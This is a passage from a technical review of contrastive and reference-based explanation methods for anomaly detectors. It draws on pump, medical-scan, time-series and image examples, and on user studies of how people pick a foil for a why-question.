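Newer methods mostly compare anomalies with similar cases. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) fills SHAP's background set with cases that resemble the anomaly, so the baseline reflects the same context. *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) starts from an unusual cell's ten nearest normal cells. This shows a biologist how the cell differs from the type it most resembles, rather than from cells in general.

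Other methods compare the anomaly with a prototype, a typical example that the detector has learned. *Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection via Contrast with Normal Prototypes* (2026) does this for networks of connected points, such as molecules. Its method finds the parts of the anomaly that least resemble the nearest normal prototype, and the parts of the prototype that least resemble the anomaly. The second search can reveal that the anomaly is missing something, which a list of its own features might not show.

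*ProtoX-AD* (2026) also has prototypes for different kinds of anomaly, which it creates by transforming normal data. If the nearest prototype is one of these, the explanation shows what the reading resembles instead of what it departs from. That could help a mechanic who knows the pressure is low and has to decide whether the cause is a leak or a blocked filter, provided the artificial anomalies look like real faults.

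### Shapley values for anomaly scores

The method that Takeishi and Kawahara propose doesn't use one fixed reference. It chooses new values for the switched-off features each time, so as to make the reading look as normal as possible:

$$v(S) = \min_{y} e(y) \quad \text{with } y_S = x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x$$

Here $e$ is the anomaly score, $x$ is the anomaly, and $S$ is the set of features that keep their actual values. The other features can change, but only to nearby values. $v(S)$ is therefore how much of the anomaly remains when only the features in $S$ are held fixed.

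For the pump, if power stays at 1, flow can rise to 1, and the score falls to 0. If flow stays at 0, power can fall to 0, with the same result. The score is 1 only if both keep their actual values, so each receives 0.5. This equal split correctly reflects that neither reading is odd by itself. But half of the explanation compares the pump with full load and the other half with idling, so the mechanic still doesn't know where to look.

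With many features, finding the best values for every subset would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara search only once for each feature and once with all the features free, then average the results. With several normal modes, averaging could bring back the in-between states that the method otherwise avoids. In their test with artificial anomalies, the median score was about 0.75, only slightly above the 0.72 for nearest neighbours. Tritscher and colleagues found that on photographs the search often made changes too small to see, which made the detector classify the image as normal but left the bent wire in place.

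*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) splits the anomaly score into errors on individual features before explaining it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained on mostly normal records, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. The method picks the features with the largest errors and uses KernelSHAP to explain the value the network reconstructed for each.

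One example is a large prescription of painkillers for a 30-year-old man. The network predicted a much smaller amount because he was young, had no other illnesses and had received a prescription five days earlier. His recent car accident raised the prediction closer to the actual amount. An investigator who sees this might decide that the prescription was justified.

Antwarg and colleagues also gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations for 114 unusual warranty claims. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained the anomaly, and the four experts they interviewed found the explanations helpful. In a separate test on 5,000 artificial anomalies with known causes, seven explanations left out a feature because of the background set, and using a larger set fixed all seven.

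A Shapley value can still point to the wrong sensor when the readings depend on each other. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied pairs of sensors in which only the second was faulty. In some cases, the probability of identifying the healthy sensor as faulty approached one as the fault grew. A simpler test, which used a single term of the Shapley formula instead of the full average, kept this probability reasonably small. When the sensors were independent, both tests had the same error rate.

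### Explaining the deviation instead of the prediction

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, raise an objection that applies whichever normal case one chooses. They consider models that predict a quantity, such as a building's energy use, and raise an alarm when the actual value $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. The anomaly is the gap, $f(x) - y$. They prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the same attributions whatever $y$ is. For integrated gradients, this is because $y$ is not one of the inputs $x$, so subtracting it doesn't change any of the slopes.

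Suppose a model predicts that a building will use 150 units of energy on an average day at 15 °C, and 10 more for every degree below that. At 10 °C it predicts 200, so a comparison with the average day attributes +50 to temperature. The attribution is +50 whether the building actually used 250 units, 150, or exactly the predicted 200, in which case nothing was wrong.

Idé and Abe's alternative, *likelihood compensation*, looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would make the actual value normal. It minimises

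$$\frac{\bigl(y - f(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual size of the prediction error. The first term rewards a good fit to the actual value, and the other two keep the correction small and limit it to a few inputs. If the building used 250 units, the correction is about −5 °C. The building behaved as if the day had been five degrees colder, perhaps because someone left the windows open. If it used 150 units, the correction is about +5 °C.

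The corrected input $x + \delta$ is the reference, so this method needs no archive of normal cases. Idé and Abe designed it for users who don't have one, such as a building manager who bought the prediction system from a company that doesn't share its training data.

Their proof is correct, but it covers only attributions of the prediction or of the plain gap. The actual value matters when the squared gap is being explained. With 250 units used, the squared gap is 2,500 at 10 °C and would be 10,000 at 15 °C, so the cold weather's attribution is −7,500 because it makes the high consumption less surprising. With 150 units used, its attribution is +2,500, the entire anomaly score. The problem is therefore the choice of output to explain, not the reference. Sipple and Youssef, and Takeishi and Kawahara, avoid it by explaining the anomaly score itself. The objection applies more to Antwarg and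 colleagues, whose SHAP values explain the expected amount of painkillers and not its distance from the actual amount.

### Hidden faults and drifting machines

All of these comparisons assume that we know which cases are normal, but an archive can contain old faults that nobody noticed. Sipple and Youssef filter the archive with the detector's own scores. This removes the faults that the detector detects, but a detector trained on a long-running fault may have learned to score it as normal. Clustering could then make the problem worse, because it can give a small cluster of old faults as many reference points as a large cluster of normal cases. A new and more severe version of the old fault would be closest to the faulty reference points, and the explanation would show only how the fault had worsened.

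Some developers deliberately include anomalies among the background cases. *ShaTS* (2025), a Shapley method for industrial networks, uses 500 background cases, of which 12.1% are anomalous, the same share as in the training data. This makes sense if the question is how an alarm differs from that data as a whole. But if the foil is "normal", about 60 of the 500 cases should not be there. If the detector scored every anomaly 1 and every normal case 0, including them would reduce the total to explain from 1 to about 0.88, and features that the alarm shares with other anomalies would receive smaller attributions.

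Normal behaviour also changes over time. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of reference data as unimportant as long as they have the same distribution as the training data. Ageing machines and seasonal changes in buildings break that condition. For forecasts of natural systems, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests an average that varies with the day of the year, so a January day is compared with other January days. Another option is a second run of the same forecast, which serves the same purpose as the similar machine.

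However, a moving reference can hide slow damage. Suppose a pump's vibration grows by 1% a week. Each week's reading is almost normal compared with the previous week's, but after a year the vibration is 68% above where it began. A comparison with readings from when the pump was new would reveal the wear, but it would also pick up every harmless change since then, such as a new type of filter. If an alarm goes off, the recent readings are better for finding a sudden fault, and the old ones for deciding whether the pump is wearing out.

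## Can one construct the normal version of an anomaly?

When no recorded reading makes a good reference, a program can construct one by changing the anomaly until the detector classifies it as normal. The changes then serve as the explanation. MiCE does much the same with reviews. Anyone can judge whether an edited review still makes sense, but few people can do that for a pressure curve or a brain scan.

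Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, describe the ideal constructed reference with one formula. They wrote it for image classifiers, but it also fits anomaly detection if the foil is "normal". The reference is the $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x - x'\| - \log R(x') - \log S(x')$$

Here $x$ is the input to be explained, $R(x')$ is the probability that $x'$ is a realistic example, and $S(x')$ is the probability that the model gives to the foil. Leaving out any of the terms causes a different failure:

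- Without the distance, any typical normal case would do, even one from the wrong mode.
- Without $R$, the search can settle on an input that merely fools the detector. This happened with Tritscher and colleagues' photographs of bent wire.
- Without $S$, nothing pushes the input towards the foil, so it can stay almost as it was.

The pump draws full power (1) but moves no more water than when it idles (0), and its anomaly score is (power − flow)². The smallest change that brings the score to zero sets both readings to 0.5, a straight-line distance of 0.71. But this pump never runs at half load, so $R$ should rule that change out. Two repairs remain, lowering the power to idle or raising the flow to full load, and each has a distance of 1. If a program returns only one of them, its user won't see the other, equally small repair.

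### Several repairs for one image

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) deliberately produce more than one repair. In one example, an image of a handwritten digit is normal if the digit is red or is a 1. Their method turns a green 7, which is neither, into a red 7 and into a green 1, showing the two ways it could have been normal. A heatmap of the same kind of anomaly highlighted the horizontal bar of the 7, which distinguishes it from a 1, but did not show that colour also mattered.

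The repairs come from a network called the generator. It receives an image, the anomaly score that the result should have, and a number that says which kind of repair to make. During training, it has to meet five demands:

- The detector must give the new image roughly the requested score.
- A second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, must fail to spot the new image as generated.
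- If the requested score is the one the image already has, the generator must return the image unchanged.
- The generator must be able to turn the new image back into the original.
- A third network, which sees the original and the new image, must be able to tell which kind of repair the generator made.

The first two demands correspond to $S$ and $R$ in the formula. The next two keep the change small, and the last keeps the repairs different from each other. To explain an anomaly, the user requests a score of zero once for each kind of repair. The 2024 experiments used two kinds.

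Liznerski and colleagues tried this on grey and coloured digits, small photographs of ten types of object, and German traffic signs. In each test they treated some classes as normal and the rest as anomalies. When eights and nines were both normal, the generator turned some anomalies into eights and others into nines. When speed signs were normal, it turned a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit into one that imposes it.

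However, two different repairs do not always reveal two reasons for the alarm. When ships were the only normal class, a photograph of something else had one obvious fault, but the generator still had to produce two distinguishable results, which it mostly did by changing the background. For one of the detectors, the third network could tell the two kinds of repair apart in about 93% of cases, so they counted as well separated. A user might wrongly conclude that the colour of the water contributed to the alarm.

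The generator also sometimes changed more than necessary, for example both the colour and the digit when changing either would have been enough. Liznerski and colleagues attribute this to training that reaches a good but suboptimal solution.

### What a detector will accept

A repair explains an alarm only if the detector's output is meaningful. Liznerski and colleagues compared three detectors. The first is an ordinary classifier trained to separate normal images from a large collection of unrelated ones. HSC was trained on the same two collections, but it places normal images close together and scores other images by their distance from the normal ones. DSVDD also uses distance but was trained without the unrelated images.

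The table shows the results for photographs when one class is normal. The first column of numbers is the chance that the detector gives a real anomaly a higher score than a normal image. The next column is the same chance for a repaired image, so 50% means the detector cannot distinguish repaired images from normal ones. The last column is the distance from the repaired images to real normal ones, measured with a separate image network and scaled so that the anomalies' own distance is 100%.

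| Detector | Anomaly scores higher | Repaired image scores higher | Distance from real normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96.0% | 47.5% | 116% |
| HSC | 95.9% | 49.9% | 300% |
| DSVDD | 55.4% | 54.6% | 116% |

DSVDD was a weak detector that could hardly tell the anomalies from normal images, so the generator didn't need to change them much and sometimes just reproduced them. The repaired images count as normal, but most of the originals already did.

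HSC is more worrying because it is a good detector. It accepted the repairs as readily as real normal images, even though they were three times as far from real normal images as the anomalies had been. Liznerski and colleagues describe the repairs for HSC and the classifier as mostly about as realistic as the anomalies, which is true of their other data sets but not of HSC on photographs. A detector that performs well on real anomalies can evidently still accept artificial images that look like nothing in the archive.

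Liznerski and colleagues also trained new detectors on repaired images instead of real normal ones. On grey digits, the classifier trained this way worked well, scoring the anomaly higher than the normal image 91.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training. On photographs, it did so only 59.0% of the time, compared with 96.0% after ordinary training. The repaired photographs therefore contain little of what makes a normal photograph normal, although the original classifier classified them as normal.

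Developers can still learn about the detector from strange repairs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise anomalies but showed it only blue ones. It gave an anomaly a higher score than a normal image only 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the classifier trained on unrelated images. Its repairs looked roughly normal for a blue zero, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. A developer who saw these repairs could guess that the classifier had learned to look for blue.

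The published version, *Reimagining Anomalies* (2026), extends the method to larger photographs with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. If cats are the normal class, the prompt is "cat". This should make the results more realistic, but they also depend on what Stable Diffusion learned about cats from other pictures, so some of the changes may not reflect what the detector classifies as normal.

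### "Like A, except for B"

A repaired sensor curve usually needs a description, while a repaired image can be clear without one. In *PUPAE*, Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024) looked at how specialists in several fields write about odd recordings, and found that they repeatedly say the pattern would be like A, except for corruption B. In one example, a cash machine's use resembled that of two others "except for a large spike".

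PUPAE fills in this template automatically. For A, it takes the nearest normal stretch of the training data, so this part of the explanation is a real case. For B, it tries eight corrections on the anomaly:

- stretching or shrinking it in time
- shifting parts of it in time
- ignoring a section
- smoothing it
- reversing it
- turning it upside down
- removing a steady trend
- rescaling the parts before and after a break separately

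For each correction $f$, it computes

$$\frac{d\bigl(f(A^*),\, T\bigr)}{d(A^*,\, T)}$$

where $A^*$ is the anomaly, $T$ is the normal stretch and $d$ is the distance between two curves. It reports the correction with the lowest ratio, turned around so that it describes what went wrong. Some corrections could cheat. Ignoring a section always brings two curves closer, and a curve stretched far enough becomes almost a straight line, which is surprisingly close to everything. PUPAE therefore charges a penalty for ignored data and limits stretching to between 80% and 120% of the original length. These rules do the work of the distance term in the formula, since they define what counts as a small change.

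In a heart recording with an anomaly too subtle to see, the flagged two seconds were 15.3 units from the nearest normal stretch. Allowing the beats to shift in time cut the distance to 2.3, so only the timing was abnormal. A cardiologist identified the anomaly as a compensation beat, in which a short beat is followed by a long one. For a cooling fan, the explanation was that the anomaly would match the data at 70.2 seconds except for a 9.1% change in speed, which occurred because someone had braked the fan with magnets.

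The choice of A also matters. Apart from a spike, a factory's power use might resemble its use on 25 December, when it is behaving as it does on a holiday, or on 4 December, when it is behaving as it does on a working day. The spike may be identical in both cases.

For a larger test, Der and colleagues inserted one of eight kinds of corruption into each of 9,600 recordings. The detector found 7,831 of them, and PUPAE named the right corruption for 84% of those. It was right at least 96% of the time for five of the eight kinds, and most of the errors came from the other three:

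| Corruption | Found by the detector | Named correctly | Most frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change of level | 1,173 | 671 | Steady trend (230) |
| Shifts in timing | 907 | 396 | Change of speed (286) |
| Spike | 470 | 298 | Noise (156) |

The wrong answers are often reasonable repairs. If a curve has a jump in the middle, removing an upward or downward trend can bring it almost as close to normal as correcting the jump. But a technician would look for a different cause in each case, because a jump suggests a sudden event and a trend suggests a gradual change.

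The 84% also comes from a test that favours PUPAE. Most of the corruptions came from a benchmark by Amazon researchers, but Der and colleagues added two that their method can undo and left out two for which several corrections could be right. PUPAE also allows only one correction at a time. Der and colleagues consider combined faults very rare, based on standard test data and conversations with specialists.

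Unlike the generator of Liznerski and colleagues, PUPAE does not use the detector. It explains how the recording differs from normal data, which is what a technician wants to know, but it would not reveal whether the detector raised the alarm for a bad reason.

Most other work on constructed versions of time series explains classifiers, which sort recordings into known categories. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that swap one segment for another, including some that replace the most anomalous segment. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenFacts* that existing methods for recordings from several sensors often produce curves that are implausible or fail to change the label. Their method starts from a typical example of the other category and keeps the result close to realistic data. In tests on radar recordings of gestures and the paths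 of handwritten letters, its results were 18.7% more plausible than those of the alternatives and the easiest for people to interpret. They conclude that changing as few values as possible is not enough.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) describes a network that produces a changed recording in a single step instead of running a new search each time. Its developers used anomaly detectors to check whether the results were plausible on 13 data sets. This check is sensible when the model being explained is a classifier, but if it is an anomaly detector, the check would need a second, independent detector, because the repair is designed so that the first one accepts it.

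### Explaining a whole group of anomalies

Someone affected by a detector may want to know what it treats as normal in general. If police or immigration officers follow up on its alarms, the public has an interest in knowing too. In *CXAD*, Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi (2025) argue that explanations of single cases cannot show this, and they look for contrasts between the whole group of anomalies and the whole group of normal cases.

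The contrasts are made of semantic tags, which are labels people can understand. Suppose a detector flags 200 portraits from a large collection, and nearly all of them carry the tag "hat" or "sunglasses" while hardly any of the other portraits do. We would learn more about the detector from those two tags than from 200 repaired portraits. The idea goes back to *Coverage-based Outlier Explanation* (Wu, Akoglu and Davidson, 2019), which treated the task as a version of set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list.

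*CXAD* defines three versions of the problem. The first is to find a contrastive explanation, and the second is to find a strongly contrastive one. Davidson and colleagues give exact algorithms for both, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. The third is to find several strongly contrastive explanations, for data with many types of anomaly. They prove that this version is computationally intractable, so they solve it with integer linear programming, a general technique that can be slow on large problems. It is presumably harder because the program also has to work out which anomalies belong together.

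They tested the three versions on photographs of celebrities, texts from a collection of hate speech, and COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants that researchers often use to study fairness. They chose these because the correct explanations are clear or well known, so they could check the answers. But the tags describe the anomalies, not the detector's calculations. If the people in hats were all photographed outdoors, the detector might be reacting to the sky, and no tag would show this unless someone had labeled the sky.

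For tabular data, *Explaining Outliers and Anomalous Groups via Subspace Density Contrastive Loss* (2024) presents a method that explains a single anomaly or an anomalous group relative to a reference population. The explanation includes possible ways to "repair" the anomaly.

### Repairs as reference inputs

A generator can change things that don't affect the model's output. If it makes a scan slightly brighter while removing a tumour, the difference between the original and repaired images includes the change in brightness. One remedy is to use the repaired image as the reference input for an attribution method such as integrated gradients. A pixel that the generator didn't change then gets no attribution, and one that it changed gets little if it barely affects the model's output.

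Shih and colleagues designed GANMEX, an early method of this kind, to explain why an image belongs to one class rather than another that the user names. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 rather than a 6, a good reference keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attribution then highlights the strokes that differ between the two digits. With a black reference, the explanation looked nearly the same whichever digit the user named.

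To measure this, they used pictures of objects pasted onto background scenes. If the fact and the foil had the same object but different scenes, the credit should fall on the scene. The table shows the average credit per pixel in the part that the two classes share, divided by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better:

| Reference | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
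|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the foil | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the foil | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best on both. But when only the scene differed, even GANMEX scored slightly above 1, which means that the shared part still received more credit per pixel than the part that differed.

Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that an explanation can reflect the generator rather than the classifier. GANMEX trains its generator against the classifier being explained. The researchers compared this with a generator that learned about the classes from a separate network. The references looked similar, but when the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, the explanations based on the separate generator hardly changed. They showed how a 0 differs from a 6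 in general, and would have shown the same for a classifier that had learned nothing about digits. GANMEX's explanations degraded as the classifier's weights were randomized.

Written explanations can similarly fail to match the detector's scores. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) examines a system that scores short clips and also describes anomalies in words. For a video of an earthquake, the system described a sudden car accident, but its anomaly score stayed below 0.2 throughout. When asked what would be anomalous without the earthquake, it described an ordinary street, and the score again stayed below 0.2. The contrast between the two descriptions does not appear in the scores.

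### Healthy versions of medical scans

Medicine gives a particularly good reason to construct a reference, because the sign of a disease can be something missing. In pressure recordings, some disorders of the oesophagus appear as dark areas where waves of contraction are missing. A collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a missing boundary. A black reference would hide these signs, just as it hid the black parts of the killer whale.

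*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* therefore sets three conditions for a meaningful reference, which it calls semantic missingness:

1. The classifier finds no evidence of the disease in it.
2. It is a plausible scan.
3. It is close to the patient's own scan.

Black, blurred and random images can meet the first condition but fail the second. A real scan of a healthy person meets the first two but shows someone else's anatomy.

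With a perfect healthy version $x^*$ of the scan as the reference, integrated gradients would give credit only to the diseased pixels. Real generators are imperfect. For any reference $b$, the researchers prove that

$$\|IG(x; b) - IG(x; x^*)\| \le C\,\|b - x^*\|$$

where $IG(x; b)$ is the list of attributions with $b$ as the reference, and $C$ depends on how steep the classifier's output is and how abruptly its slope changes. A reference closer to the perfect one therefore has a lower ceiling on its error. It could still have a larger actual error, because the formula gives only the worst case. The theorem also takes for granted that the comparison with a healthy version is the right one.

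To check whether a closer reference helps in practice, the researchers added a tumour-shaped object to half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to spot it. Each altered scan therefore had a perfect reference, its untouched original. The explanations got gradually worse as the reference changed from the untouched scan to a generated one, then to a black image.

For real patients, they built healthy versions in two ways. One compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier sees a healthy patient, and turns it back into an image. The other adds noise to the scan and then removes it with a diffusion model that has been told to produce a healthy result. The table shows how much of the attribution fell outside the area that the data sets mark as diseased:

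| Reference | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Average of healthy scans | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| One random healthy scan | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Constructed with the code | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Constructed with noise | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The comparison with random healthy scans is the most useful here because it shows that a reference has to resemble the patient as well as be healthy. The advantage over the best simple reference ranges from 9 percentage points for the oesophagus to only 2 for chest X-rays.

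The constructed scan did much worse as an explanation on its own. When the researchers subtracted it from the patient's scan, 87% to 97% of the difference lay outside the diseased area, depending on the generator and the type of scan. Most of what the generators changed was therefore irrelevant to the disease, and integrated gradients filtered out some of it.

Even with the best reference, 85% of the attribution on chest X-rays fell outside the marked area. The explanations may be poor, or the classifier may really use other parts of the image. The marks show where the disease is, not which parts the classifier used, so a reference that concentrates attribution in the marked area could make a badly trained classifier seem better than it is.

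Unlike the other method, the diffusion model works without the classifier, which the researchers consider an advantage because it rules out circular reasoning. But in their work on GANMEX, Shih and colleagues found that a generator trained without the classifier gave explanations that were not specific to that classifier. Replacing the medical classifier's weights with random numbers would show whether the diffusion method has the same weakness.

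### When two repairs are equally small

If two repairs are equally small, as with the pump, none of these methods can determine which is right. A generator that makes several versions can show both, but choosing between them takes outside information, such as the pump's control log.

*Anlu* (2026) gives the detector a reference recording that shows what is normal, along with the recording to be checked. Each training example combines one recording with two references, chosen so that the correct labels differ. For instance, a missing event is anomalous if it occurs in the reference, but normal if the reference shows that it can be absent. A detector that ignored the reference would give the same score both times, so it could not be right about both.

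With such a detector, an operator could submit an hour of full-load running as the reference for the pump. The only obvious way to make the reading normal would then be to raise the flow.

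## Who should choose the contrast?

An operator who gives a detector an hour of full-load running to compare with has chosen the contrast herself. The designer could instead have built in a default, used whatever is typical in the data, or had the system work out what the operator expected. For the pump that draws full power but moves no more water than when it idles, the four approaches might work like this:

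| Who chooses | How | Reference | Sensor that gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Sets both sensors to zero | Idling | Power |
| Data | Gives the median of each sensor, when the pump idles 90% of the time | Idling | Power |
| Operator | Asks why this isn't normal full-load running | Full load | Flow |
| System | Finds in the control log that someone set the pump to full load | Full load | Flow |

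The designer's default and the median stay the same for every alarm, so both compare the pump with its idle state even when someone has set it to full load.

### Zeros, medians and most common values

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, would like users to choose the contrast. Their method explains a label by what is present in the input and what is absent. In their medical example, a cough, cold and fever suggest flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills or mucus then points to flu. To define absence, the method needs a *base value* for every feature, which is the value that carries no signal or is least interesting.

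The base values determine which changes the method may try. To find out which present features are enough for the label, it looks for a simpler input $x'$ that keeps the label and satisfies

$$|x'_i - b_i| \le |x_i - b_i|$$

for every feature $i$, where $x_i$ is the actual value and $b_i$ is the base value. Simplifying therefore means moving towards the base values. To find out which absences matter, the method looks for a small change away from the base values that alters the label. For one refused loan, it reported that the lender would still have refused if the applicant had needed no co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had more money in the bank, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

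In an earlier method, some of the same researchers assumed that every feature was a positive number and that zero was its least interesting value. That works for a handwritten digit if zero means no ink, but not for a patient with a body temperature of 35 °C. If the base value is zero, simplifying the patient's record means lowering the temperature towards freezing, whereas with a base value of 37 °C it means making the temperature more normal.

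Dhurandhar and colleagues expect explanations to be most useful when users choose the base values, but they accept that a data set may have too many features for this, or that users may know too little about them. In that case, they use the median for numerical features because they consider it the least interesting value and extreme values hardly affect it. If a feature is zero in most records, its median is also zero, while its average is not. For categorical features, they use the most common value because rarer values are more likely to surprise the user. For example, most people's health records show no cancer, so having cancer stands out.

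These fallbacks are sensible, but they depend on who is in the data. In records from a cancer clinic, the most common diagnosis would be cancer, so the method would treat a patient without it as the unusual case.

### People ask about what surprised them

Rare events in the data aren't always the ones that surprise people. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) describes a man named Marty who loves his aunt and tends to show his feelings. (This is the psychologist Dale Miller, not Tim Miller, who brought Lipton's terms to AI.) If Marty doesn't cry at his aunt's funeral, someone who knows him may be surprised, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there cries either. Judged by frequency alone, not crying is normal.

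Their explanation is that people mostly work out what would have been normal after the event. The event brings alternatives to mind, and it seems surprising if a different outcome comes to mind easily. Some of these alternatives are memories of similar occasions, and others are constructed on the spot. The two ways of finding a reference for an anomaly are the same: looking up a similar normal case or constructing one.

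On this account, a "why" question reveals what the questioner considered normal. "Why was John angry?" implies that it would have been normal for him not to be. The listener can reject that assumption by replying "Why not?", which is sometimes the right answer. For example, an operator may ask about a reading that is normal for a pump that has just started. An explanation that only lists how the reading differs from what she expected would not correct her mistake.

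A why-question often doesn't state the alternative. Kahneman and Miller describe a 1981 experiment in which student nurses and graduate nurses explained why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned something about the profession, such as the respect it receives, while the graduates more often mentioned something about themselves, such as liking people. This difference disappeared when the question included a foil. Most people in both groups talked about nursing when asked why they had chosen it rather than another profession, and about themselves when asked why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not. The two groups had apparently understood the original question differently.

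People may also disagree about a cause because they have different comparisons in mind. In an example that Kahneman and Miller take from two legal philosophers, a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips because she remembers many days when he had the ulcer but no indigestion (a T-contrast). His doctor blames the ulcer because other patients eat parsnips without trouble (an O-contrast). The pump's operator and its manufacturer could disagree in the same way, because the operator remembers last week and the manufacturer knows hundreds of similar pumps.

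*The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) later supported part of this theory. Its two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, confirmed that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows unusual rather than routine behaviour. This fits the idea that easily imagined alternatives matter, though regret is not the same as asking for an explanation.

Miller concludes that a system has to ask for the foil or infer it, perhaps from the user's gestures or gaze. If it can do neither, it can use the normal case. For example, a patient diagnosed with glaucoma could see a comparison with typical people who don't have the disease.

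Even when the foil is known, a good explanation may also depend on what the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment in which people read a police report about a man named George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to another person. They chose causes they believed the listener didn't know, so the explanation depended on whether the listener already had information about George or about the fight.

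### Asking for the foil or guessing it

The simplest way to learn the foil is to let users state it, as in "why did you do X instead of F?" *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) recommends this for programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, because the foil needs to match what the user expected. Merrick and Taly's procedure also starts with the user's question.

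However, users don't always know what to ask. Someone who sees a sentiment score of +0.6 may find it odd without having expected any particular number. Even a user who can name the foil can rarely supply a reference input to go with it, such as the list of numbers that should replace each word, so the designer still has to choose it.

Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to infer the foil instead. Their program explains the behaviour of an automated home or office, where rules such as "if the room is above 25 °C and someone is in it, turn on the fan" control the devices. When a user asks about something the system did, the program scores every other rule on four cues:

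- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that acted
- whether the user created it
- how often it has acted
- how often the system has explained it to the user before

The program measures similarity by dividing the number of conditions that two rules share by the total number of different conditions in the two rules. Suppose the air conditioning comes on because the room is above 25 °C, someone is in it and it is summer. The rule for the fan has two of these three conditions and no others, so its similarity is 2/3. The program then compares each rule with two imaginary rules, one with the best score on every cue and one with the worst. The rule that does best in this comparison becomes the foil.

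The program then reports that the air conditioning came on instead of the fan, and lists the conditions that triggered the air conditioning. By Lipton's test, it should leave out the two conditions that the rules share. The four cues are also assumptions about what people expect. Herbold and colleagues tried the program in four office scenarios. These show that it works technically, but they don't measure how often it guesses correctly.

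The list of rules makes guessing easier because the foil has to be something one of the rules would produce. A neural network has no such list, though similar cues may be available, such as the pump's control log. Language models might also infer a foil from a question's wording, but *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), which compares how people and language models do this, found no earlier work on how well the two agree.

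A wrong guess about the foil produces a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. The user may not notice unless the explanation names the foil. An operator told that "the power use is too high" might go and check the motor, but if told that it is "too high *for idling*", she could at least object that the pump wasn't supposed to be idling. A wrong guess may do little harm if the foil hardly changes the explanation, as with many of Eberle and colleagues' medical biographies.

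### What user studies have found

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what explanation they would like in scenarios about a program that classifies text. One group chose from a list, and the other answered in their own words. When the program's output was what they expected, most people wanted no explanation. When the output was unexpected, they tended to prefer an explanation of how the system works internally, though the answers depended partly on whether people had a list to choose from.

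The first result supports the idea that surprise prompts people to ask. The second is less favorable to contrastive explanation, because a person who suspects the program is faulty may want to know how it works, and a list of differences from the expected case may not help with that.

An unrequested explanation can make a satisfied user doubt a system's output. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) studied a system that rates the emotion in a text and shows how it rated each word. The word ratings reassured some users who had thought the overall rating was wrong, because they saw that many of the words were rated roughly right. But some users who had agreed with the overall rating began to doubt it after noticing mistakes in individual words.

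*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024) reports the most detailed test of inferred foils. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI suggested Pilates for her. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

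To predict what people would choose, the researchers collected answers from other people who had no help and fitted a simple scoring formula to them. They fitted another set of weights to the answers of an exercise expert. The contribution of each aspect $c$, such as intensity or flexibility, to the explanation was

$$\phi_c = w_c\bigl[g_c(x, \text{fact}) - g_c(x, \text{foil})\bigr]$$

Here $g_c$ measures how well an exercise suits person $x$ in that respect, and $w_c$ is the expert's weight for it. The contributions sum to the difference between the two exercises' scores, so they satisfy completeness. Because Natalie is the same in both terms, the method needs no reference person. GPT-4 then turned the differences into sentences.

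Each of the 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for how well they had done at the start, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong:

| Help | Correct afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| AI's choice with the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
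| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

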